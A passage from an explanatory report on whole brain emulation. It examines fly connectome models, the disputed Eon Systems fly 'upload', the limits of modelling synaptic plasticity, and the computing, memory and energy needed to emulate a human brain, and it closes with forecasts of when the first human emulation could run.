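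That one number was the only parameter they fitted, and they chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. They then tested the model, without further changes, on feeding and the grooming of the antennae. They stimulated taste or touch neurons in the model, noted which others became active, and silenced some to see which ones mattered. They compared the results with calcium imaging and with experiments that switched the same neurons on or off in living flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. It also correctly predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

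Because the model has only one fitted parameter, this is strong evidence that wiring determines a good deal of what these circuits do. But both circuits are fairly direct paths from sensation to movement. The model neurons stay silent unless stimulated, while real brains are always active. Dopamine and serotonin neurons simply excite their targets in the model, so it has no hunger, arousal or mood. Nobody has yet simulated a fly brain in which all the neurons have their normal background activity.

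### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the connections, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire rule. The 2024 model used the same components, and its lead author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. The 91 per cent also appears to come from that model's 164 predictions. Those tests involved no virtual body, so the figure does not measure how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

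Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering, one sets forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The movement changes what the body senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They described the visual activity as "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

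Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that this arrangement hides the brain model's mistakes. If the body can already walk, almost any signal to go forward will produce a convincing walk, even one from a random number generator. The surroundings were also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each step.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem directly in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Sensors in the fly's legs fed into the worm network, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the legs. They trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies, and kept the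 worm network's parameters fixed. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs and the two species' nervous systems have very little in common.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, explained that even 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for a trained network to find patterns that move the legs sensibly. The trained network produced the walking, and the worm's brain was little more than a source of signals. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a trained artificial network, without a connectome.

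The sphinx does not exactly copy Eon's method, because Eon set its brain-to-body connections by hand and used controllers trained beforehand. But it shows that a system with entirely the wrong brain can behave in a lifelike way, so lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that the brain is right. A better test would be to replace the fly's connectome with a scrambled one of the same size, repeat any training, and see whether the simulated fly does worse. Researchers could also compare activity inside the model with recordings from real flies, or silence the same neuron in both and check that the same behaviour fails. The 2024 fly model passed tests of this last kind, so the sphinx does little to weaken the evidence for that model.

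Shiu accepted much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said the company had partly wanted to show that the subject was exciting and no longer science fiction. Eon had already warned in its technical account that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does, but Andregg had announced the fly as "a real uploaded animal".

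A human emulation would face the same difficulty. It would need an interface between the model's motor neurons and a virtual voice, and engineers would probably train that interface on recordings of people speaking, perhaps including the person scanned. A good enough interface could make a badly flawed brain model sound fluent and familiar, so friends and relatives would be poor judges of whether the upload had worked.

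### Learning and plasticity

Most brain models keep their synapses at fixed strengths. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories for this reason, and a human emulation built the same way couldn't either.

Some kinds of plasticity are easy to model. A synapse's supply of transmitter runs down when it fires repeatedly and recovers within seconds, and equations with a few parameters describe this well. The changes behind lasting memory are harder. One widely used rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, adjusts a synapse's strength *w* according to Δt, the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's:

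Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The constants *A₊* and *A₋* set the size of the change, and the two time constants set how quickly it fades as the spikes get further apart in time. If the sender fires just before the receiver, and so may have helped to cause its spike, the synapse gets stronger. If the sender fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. This basic rule fails to reproduce the effects of rapid bursts or of different firing rates. Rules that strengthen synapses between cells active together can also be unstable, because a stronger synapse makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens the synapse further. Modellers have to add something to stabilise them. More elaborate versions track calcium inside the cell. A full model would also need to grow new connections and remove old ones.

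Scanning can't supply the missing rules, because a destructive scan captures each synapse only once. A large synapse in the scan might have been large for decades or might have grown that morning. Scanning one animal before training and another afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because individuals differ even without training. In worms, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals of the same age. Researchers can watch some synapses change in living animals under a microscope, but only in small numbers and near the surface of the brain. Lasting changes also take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions.

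Errors in these rules would accumulate. Suppose an emulation's memories depended on synaptic changes that faded 0.1 per cent a day faster than they should, with nothing to renew them. The error would be undetectable in a week of testing, but after ten years less than 3 per cent of the original change would remain. Real memories are more robust because people recall and reinforce them, but an emulation meant to last for centuries needs learning rules that are correct over that time. No one has tested a model's learning over even one animal's lifetime.

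The effects of drugs and genetic disorders are another reason for concern. A tenth of a milligram of LSD, which acts mainly on one type of serotonin receptor, changes perception and thought for hours without altering the brain's wiring. In fragile X syndrome, the loss of a single protein that regulates synapses causes intellectual disability and often severe anxiety. An emulation in which one receptor or protein was modeled slightly wrong might have the original person's memories but a different personality.

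On the other hand, brains tolerate a great deal of noise and damage. The two observations are compatible if the type of error matters. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.2 per cent. But if the model makes every input 20 per cent too strong, the total is 20 per cent too high. Mistakes in tracing or measuring individual synapses tend to be independent. If the model is wrong about how a receptor works, however, it repeats the mistake wherever that receptor occurs, and the effects of LSD suggest that such mistakes could be serious. More precise scanning would not correct them. That requires experiments on living tissue, covering every important type of cell and receptor.

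### Earlier promises

Researchers have promised a simulated human brain before. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that grew out of his proposal and cost about €600 million. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its goals and management. The project moved towards brain atlases, databases and computing tools, and it ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

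Blue Brain's most important recent model, published in 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The model's neurons have many compartments and realistic ion channels, and the team used it to reproduce several laboratory experiments. But the project began before large connectomes existed, so the team inferred the wiring. Software placed neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac have objected that the result has realistic statistics but not the wiring of any actual brain. The team also filled gaps in the data for young rats with measurements from mice and adult rats.

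Researchers can now measure wiring that Blue Brain had to guess. The other difficulty, that many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, is as serious as ever. The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when emulation will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, because neither project had the data that an emulation requires.

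### A generic brain or a particular person

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people. Such a model would have a human brain's structure and typical human abilities but would not replicate any particular person. The 86-billion-neuron simulation at Fudan University used an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual synapses.

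Uploading someone does not require measuring everything in their brain. If a certain type of neuron has much the same ion channels and learning rules in everybody, engineers could measure these in other people's tissue. They would have to measure the person's own connections and synaptic strengths, which hold their memories and habits. Other properties, such as the number of receptors on a given type of cell, might vary from person to person. If these properties shape temperament, filling them in with averages would make every upload a little more like the average person.

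Fruit flies offer a fairly cheap way to test whether a brain model preserves individuality. Even genetically identical flies have quirks that last for days, such as a preference for turning left. Researchers could measure the preferences of several flies, scan their brains, and check whether each model turned the way its fly had. Nobody has done this. A model built from pooled data would presumably fail the test.

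Generic and personal emulations would both count towards a majority of minds in 2100. Generic emulations could be copied as easily as personal ones and would be just as free from ageing. But they would not extend the life of anyone alive today, and the problems of personal scanning and testing would remain after the first generic model ran.

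## Computing power, memory and energy for one emulation

The computing power an emulation needs depends mostly on how much biological detail its model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a crude model to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers of 2025, reaches about 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. Existing machines could therefore run the crudest models, but the most detailed ones need far more computing power than anyone could plausibly build.

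### Levels of detail

Each of the roadmap's eleven levels from the fourth to the tenth adds something finer to the level before. Sandberg and Bostrom have no processing figures for the two coarsest levels or for the quantum level. Their figures for the others are:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
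| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10^27 | 10^8 |
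| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 3×10^14 |

Each processing figure is the product of three rough guesses: how many things the model tracks, how often it updates them, and how many operations each update takes. For electrophysiology, these are 10^15 compartments, 10^4 updates a second and 10^3 operations. The spiking network figure seems to be wrong, since 10^15 connections, 1,000 updates a second and 10 operations multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. The error hardly matters, because the next more detailed level needs at least a thousand times more processing.

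The level of detail an emulation needs depends on scale separation. A model can leave out small, fast events when only their combined effect matters to larger, slower ones. For example, engineers can predict how a laser beam builds up without following each atom. Synapses might be similar. Thousands of transmitter molecules cross the gap between two neurons, and if the receiving cell responds only to roughly how many arrive, one equation for the resulting current can replace them.

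Nobody knows which level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. This is a reason to doubt that level 3 is enough, since it tracks only averages, but it is weak evidence about how much detail a model needs inside each neuron. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. The Future of Humanity Institute later produced a forecasting model in which the level is random, centred on electrophysiology.

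Sandberg and Bostrom suggested starting with a very detailed model and removing detail until its behaviour changes, but that requires a detailed model that works. If a model fails today, the cause could be missing detail or wrong parameter values, and researchers can't easily tell which.

Modellers can also use more computing power to make up for understanding less about the brain. The physics of a single molecule is simpler than the workings of a synapse, so a modeller who doesn't understand synapses well can simulate their molecules instead. The first emulation might therefore be more detailed than later ones and need much more computing power, because its builders won't yet have learned what they can leave out.

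A virtual body and surroundings would add little to the computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and a body about a hundred trillion.

### The sum behind the 2025 estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the requirements for two particular models. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses that produce a current of fixed shape. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and its synapses tire with use and then recover. For a human brain, the detailed model needs about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for synapses:

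1.7×10^14 synapses × 10^4 updates per second × 8 operations per update ≈ 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s

The 10^4 is the number of steps per second when each step is 0.1 milliseconds. The eight operations update three quantities at each synapse: the transmitter it has left, the fraction that the next spike will release, and the current flowing into the receiving cell. Between spikes, the first two drift back towards their resting values, and the simplest calculation of this takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each. Calculating the current's decay towards zero takes two more operations.

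The synapse count is the least certain input. It is close to Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for the neocortex alone, and their range for the whole brain goes up to 10^15, which would make the total 8×10^19.

The neurons add only about 3×10^17 FLOP/s, or 2 per cent of the total, so a modeller has room to add detail to them. Using 500 compartments per neuron instead of five would raise their requirement to about 3×10^19 FLOP/s and triple the total. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a fully realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or something even more complicated.

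The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology is about 700 times higher than the 2025 model's, although both models track ion channels. The main reason is that the roadmap assumes 10^15 compartments, roughly one per synapse, while the 2025 model's five per neuron come to about 4×10^11. The 2025 model also leaves out neuromodulators, the brain's non-neuronal cells and long-term plasticity. Its total excludes the computing needed to fit the model's parameters beforehand, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable estimate.

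### Matching the brain's abilities

A much lower figure often appears in discussions of AI. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith reached a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs.

Carlsmith asked how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which could work in any way. A pocket calculator multiplies better than a person does without modelling neurons, and the same might be true of planning or conversation. An emulation, however, must reproduce the steps one particular kind of brain uses to get its results, including the inefficient ones.

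Part of the gap also comes from how the operations are counted. One of Carlsmith's approaches counts only the spikes that arrive at synapses, about 10^13 to 10^15 a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each. The 2025 estimate assumes that the emulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, even when nothing has happened there. An emulation can avoid some of that work, as described below, but not enough to get down to 10^15 operations a second.

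AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar view, that systems of around 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". This view is based on comparing narrow AI tasks with narrow neural ones. If such estimates are right, digital minds designed from scratch could need thousands of times less computing power than emulations. Engineers might also train a smaller network to imitate an emulation, but that network would probably count only as a simulation.

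### The Fudan simulation

A simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai already has as many neurons as the human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

The speed depended on how often the neurons fired. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30. The speed people usually quote, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of the three. Schons reports that the run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours at that speed.

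The model's wiring is mostly guesswork. The team divided the senior researcher's MRI scan into 23,863 cubes, each three millimetres wide, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second type of scan, which follows water moving along nerve fibres, showed how likely two cubes were to be connected, though not in which direction. Software then picked individual connections at random to fit those probabilities.

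Neurons in the model's cortex received 1,000 inputs on average, and those in its cerebellum received 100. Real cortical neurons can have 10,000. The model's averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the reported 47.8 trillion, perhaps because each connection acts through two types of receptor and was counted twice. Even 47.8 trillion is between a twentieth and a half of the likely number in a real brain. The model also had no learning and no delays at its synapses.

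The model's activity matched the researcher's resting brain scans with a correlation of 0.93, but the team had tuned it to those same scans, using a smaller network of 200 million neurons. When they fed it signals from his visual cortex during a picture-rating task, the average correlation across the brain was only about 0.5. The run is best understood as a test of computers, since the model falls well short of even a minimal brain emulation.

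It was a big advance as a computing test. An earlier simulation on Japan's K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, took 2,481 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Other teams have chosen detail over size. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons.

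### Why memory and communication set the pace

The Fudan model ran far more slowly than its arithmetic required. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes at most about 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need about 3.4×10^15 operations for each second of brain time. Delivering the spikes might double that. Even if each of the 14,012 GPUs managed only a trillion operations a second, which is slow for such a chip, they would finish in half a second, but the run took at least 65 seconds.

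Moving data took most of the time. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier paper on the same system, that memory access and communication were the bottleneck. A chip has to fetch a synapse's state from memory, do a few operations on it and write it back, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. When a neuron fires, the signal also has to reach every chip that holds one of its targets, and no chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished.

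The Fudan team reduced traffic between GPUs by putting strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest load by about half. They also divided the GPUs into groups. A GPU with spikes for another group sends them to a "bridge" GPU in its own group, which passes them on. This cuts the number of separate messages to about the square root of what it would otherwise be. Even so, the team estimated that ten times as many synapses would require roughly nine times as much hardware, or about 126,000 GPUs.

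In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that storing a brain model would be feasible in the foreseeable future and that processing it in real time would be harder. But since then, processing speed has grown faster than memory speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29.

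The 2025 model would need far more chips to move its data than to do its arithmetic. The H100, a GPU that many companies use for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 of them. But if each synapse has 16 bytes of data, reading all of it 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7×10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so moving the data would take about 9 million chips.

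Zanichelli and colleagues were more optimistic. They judged the model to be within reach of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, and put the cluster's theoretical peak at over 10^20 FLOP/s. That peak depends on circuits designed to multiply the large, dense grids of numbers used in AI models. Brain models are sparse and irregular, so they can make little use of those circuits.

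A better approach is to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes its state follows a known curve, so a program can calculate the whole change since the last spike in one step. That calculation takes about 100 operations, compared with eight for a single regular update, but at an average of one spike a second it replaces 10,000 updates. The computation needed for the synapses falls 800-fold, to 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s, and the required memory speed also falls steeply.

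The total falls much less, because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need updating at every step. Those updates alone take about 3×10^17 FLOP/s, so the overall saving is about 40-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues' claim of "several orders of magnitude" seems too high for this model. The saving shrinks if neurons fire more often, and most GPU software for brain models doesn't yet work this way.

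### Chips, cost and speed

With event-driven updates, the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory each one has. A synapse that can learn needs about 20 bytes for its strength, its recent activity, the address of its target neuron and the variables that control lasting change. For 1.7×10^14 synapses, this comes to 3.4 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs slightly more than 40,000 of them.

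Deleting the weakest synapses would reduce the number of chips needed. Synaptic strengths vary so widely that the weak ones may contribute little. Deleting half of all synapses would cut the requirement to about 20,000 chips, and deleting three-quarters would cut it to about 10,000. But nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model, and in a personal emulation some of the deleted synapses might hold memories. Using newer chips is safer. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold every synapse.

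At a typical 2026 rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These figures assume that level 5 detail, in its five-compartment form, is enough, and that software can keep thousands of chips working together in real time. The Fudan run, with much simpler neurons, was 65 times slower than real time.

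Such an emulation could run at no more than nine times real time, even if spikes travelled between chips instantly. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes about 345 operations per step. The H100's fastest suitable rate is about 130 trillion lower-precision operations a second, so a chip needs 11 microseconds to update its neurons for each step, which represents 100 microseconds of brain time. At five times real time, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for synapses and communication.

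Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic, but it would raise the cost and spread the neurons over more machines. At 100 times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Real signals take time to pass between neurons, so the chips could send spikes in batches, as the Fudan model did by exchanging them once per simulated millisecond. Batching would reduce the number of messages but not the amount of arithmetic.

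The limit of a few times real time applies to this model on this type of chip. Neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and processing together and compute only when spikes arrive, might go faster. The largest such machine that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion simplified neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding a human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 of these machines.

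### Electrical power and the Landauer limit

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling can roughly double that. Twenty thousand chips would therefore use about 28 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes, and 10,000 to 40,000 chips would use 14 to 56 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the emulation would use 1.4 million times as much power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2,800 an hour, a small part of the $40,000 rental, most of which pays for the chips.

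Matching the brain would take about 20 doublings in energy efficiency. Physics seems to allow this. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit forces it into one of its two possible states, whichever it was in before. The lost uncertainty must pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, the minimum heat per erased bit is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 10^-11 joules per operation, billions of times more.

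A single operation erases more than one bit. If it erased only the 32 bits of an old result, the minimum power for 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s would be about 1.3 watts. Real processors erase many intermediate bits as well, and at 1,000 bits per operation the minimum is 40 watts, about twice what the brain uses. So the Landauer limit allows an emulation of this kind to run on roughly a brain's power, although nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to that efficiency.

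The limit also applies to the brain. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. This is one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. An emulation could still need more, because it has to calculate molecular events that simply happen in a real brain.

Energy becomes a serious obstacle if an emulation needs the more detailed levels in the roadmap's table. If each operation erases 32 bits, the minimum power is about 900 watts for the roadmap's version of level 5 and 0.9 megawatts for level 6. For level 9 it is 92 gigawatts, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity for one person. Tracking every molecule would take about 0.2 per cent of the Sun's output. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less power than this, but no one has built one that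 does useful work at close to this scale.

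## When the first human emulation could run

Published dates for the first human emulation range from the early 2030s to after 2200. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are dating different events. Some estimate when a powerful enough computer will exist, and others estimate when someone will build a working emulation. The most quoted date applies only if the attempt succeeds.

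### The roadmap's hardware dates

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail. They made two estimates for each level because the processing power that a dollar bought was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend |
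|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with $1 billion could start 19 years earlier than one with $1 million on the commodity trend, and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend. If electrophysiology is enough detail, $1 million would buy the necessary hardware in 2033 on the supercomputer trend, and $1 billion would buy it in 2049 on the slower commodity trend. These dates support the roadmap's statement that human emulation should be possible before mid-century. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so the hardware for a mouse emulation should arrive 11 to 19 years before the hardware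 for a human one.

The faster trend has already proved wrong. It predicted that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a spiking network, in 2019. In 2026, that much processing power requires about 15,000 H100 chips, which rent for about $260 million a year. The slower trend has been much more accurate. If prices keep falling tenfold every 6.4 years, a year's rent will be about $800,000 in 2042, the date in the commodity column. So the commodity dates are the ones to use, and several of them are close to 2100.

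All these dates are for computers alone and leave out the time needed for scanning and modelling.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Grace (2015) quoted the roadmap correctly, giving both years for each level, but some later papers credit it with a median date of 2064. That date comes from a working paper that Sandberg wrote alone six years later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine hardware, scanning and neuroscience in one forecast. A Monte Carlo model deals with unknown quantities by drawing each of them at random, calculating the result, and repeating the process many times. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times. Each run had five steps:

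1. Draw a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it. This sets *C*, the computing power an emulation needs.
2. Draw a budget *B* between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a computing trend. Sandberg took a random sample of historical price data and fitted an S-shaped curve to it, *M(t)*, for the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*. The curve climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The hardware is ready in the first year when *M(t)* times *B* reaches *C*.
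4. Draw a date within 30 years of 2014 for the start of serious work on brain-scale scanning, and then a delay until the scanning works. The delay averages about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
5. Draw a delay for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model. It starts from the same date as the scanning work but varies more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies is ready:

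T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose one run draws level 5, which needs 10^22 FLOP/s, and a budget of $100 million. A dollar has to buy 10^14 FLOP/s, which the curve for that run might reach in 2058. If serious research starts in 2030, and scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience 35, scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2065. The arrival date for this run is therefore 2065, with neuroscience as the bottleneck.

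Among the runs that succeeded, a quarter had an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent had one before 2040. But in 20 per cent of all runs, the computing curve levelled off too low for an emulation ever to run. Including those runs lowers each of the earlier shares by a fifth.

| Year | Share of successful runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 25% | 20% |
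| 2064 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2072 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2080 | 75% | 60% |

The 2072 figure assumes that arrivals are evenly spread between 2064 and 2080. For 2100, Sandberg says only that if nobody has succeeded this century, a chance of about 10 per cent remains for later. Depending on how one reads that, 70 to 78 per cent of all runs succeed by 2100.

Even this is generous, because every run of the model assumes that brains are computable and that scientists can learn to interpret a scan. Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability that both assumptions hold, so he left it out. If it is 70 per cent, the model's chance of an emulation by 2100 falls to about a half.

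A date that assumes success can be misleading, as the paper's first versions show. They used an older set of price data, and 51 per cent of runs failed. Yet the median among successful runs was 2059, five years earlier than in the final version. One likely reason is that low ceilings turned many late arrivals into failures, which the median then excluded. Across all runs, those versions have no median date, because more than half never produce an emulation.

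### Hanson's objection to the ceiling

Robin Hanson criticised one of these early versions on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His main complaint was that, in the version he read, the price of computing neared its lowest possible level by about 2040 and then stayed there for ever. In the runs that failed, growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper than computing one in a factory-built machine, however long civilisation lasted. Hanson accepted that prices might fall more slowly, but called a permanent halt at that level "crazy implausible". He also objected that the budget never grew, as if economic growth were about to end.

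The ceiling matters much more than the budget, because without it no run would fail. If budgets grew by 3 per cent a year, they would be about 13 times larger by 2100, which is the same gain as only about seven years of progress on the commodity trend.

In an appendix, Sandberg replaced the S-curve with exponential growth, which has no ceiling, so every run eventually gets enough computing power. The median nevertheless moved later, to 2115, with a quarter of arrivals by 2101 and three-quarters by 2129. An exponential curve has a single growth rate for the whole historical record, so it follows the slow long-term average and misses the faster growth after 2000.

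With other data sources and curves, the chance of success by 2100 drops from over 70 per cent to under 25, although Sandberg wrote that they "do not change the conclusions drastically". In the most optimistic 5 per cent of the S-curves, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 10^52 operations a second, yet Sandberg's footnote gives a limit of about 10^40 for a kilogram of computer built from ordinary atoms. Extrapolating past prices over 80 years can't settle the date.

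### The model's assumptions in 2026

Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56 per cent of Sandberg's successful runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Researchers now rank the obstacles differently. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as "severely data-constrained". Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm has 300 neurons and still has no emulation, so a lack of processing power can't have held that project back.

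When a human brain emulation could run depends on how finely a model has to divide each neuron. Sandberg's requirement for level 5, which he took from the roadmap, is 10^22 FLOP/s. That would take about 150 million H100s, nearly four times the world's expected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. The five-compartment model from 2025 needs only about 20,000 chips, which would rent for $350 million a year, already within Sandberg's range of budgets. If five compartments per neuron are enough, hardware is nearly ready and Sandberg's model puts too much weight on it, but his emphasis was about right if neurons need thousands.

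His assumption about when serious research begins also needs updating. By 2026, 12 of his 30 possible start years had passed, and the industrial-scale effort he described had arguably not started. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, split between many small projects. If the start dates were evenly spread, about 40 per cent of the runs began too early. Removing them moves the average start from 2029 to 2035, which delays every run limited by scanning or neuroscience.

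Neuroscience is the hardest part to put a date on. Sandberg admitted that progress on interpreting scans is probably impossible to forecast, because researchers won't know what kind of problem it is until they have mostly solved it. Progress in recording neurons is easier to measure. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best mouse recordings now produce about 2 million a second. Schons estimates that this figure has grown about a thousandfold over the past 40 years, and at that pace recordings would reach the human figure in roughly 90 years. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth, about a hundredfold since 2008, which would shorten the wait to about 60 years.

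These extrapolations are probably too optimistic because they leave out the difficulty of seeing deep into a living brain. Any forecast of a human emulation before the 2080s therefore depends on scientists learning to infer how neurons behave from the structure and molecules of dead tissue. That breakthrough could come in ten years or not at all.

What happens next also depends on which technology arrives last. If hardware comes last, people will have watched mouse and monkey emulations work for years, and the first human one will use every chip its builders can afford. In Sandberg's model, $1 million then runs one emulation at most. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may surprise everyone, and the computers to run many copies may already exist. In most of the model's runs, $1 million then buys fewer than a thousand emulations, but in the top quarter it buys at least several billion.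 Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases.

### A survey of neuroscientists

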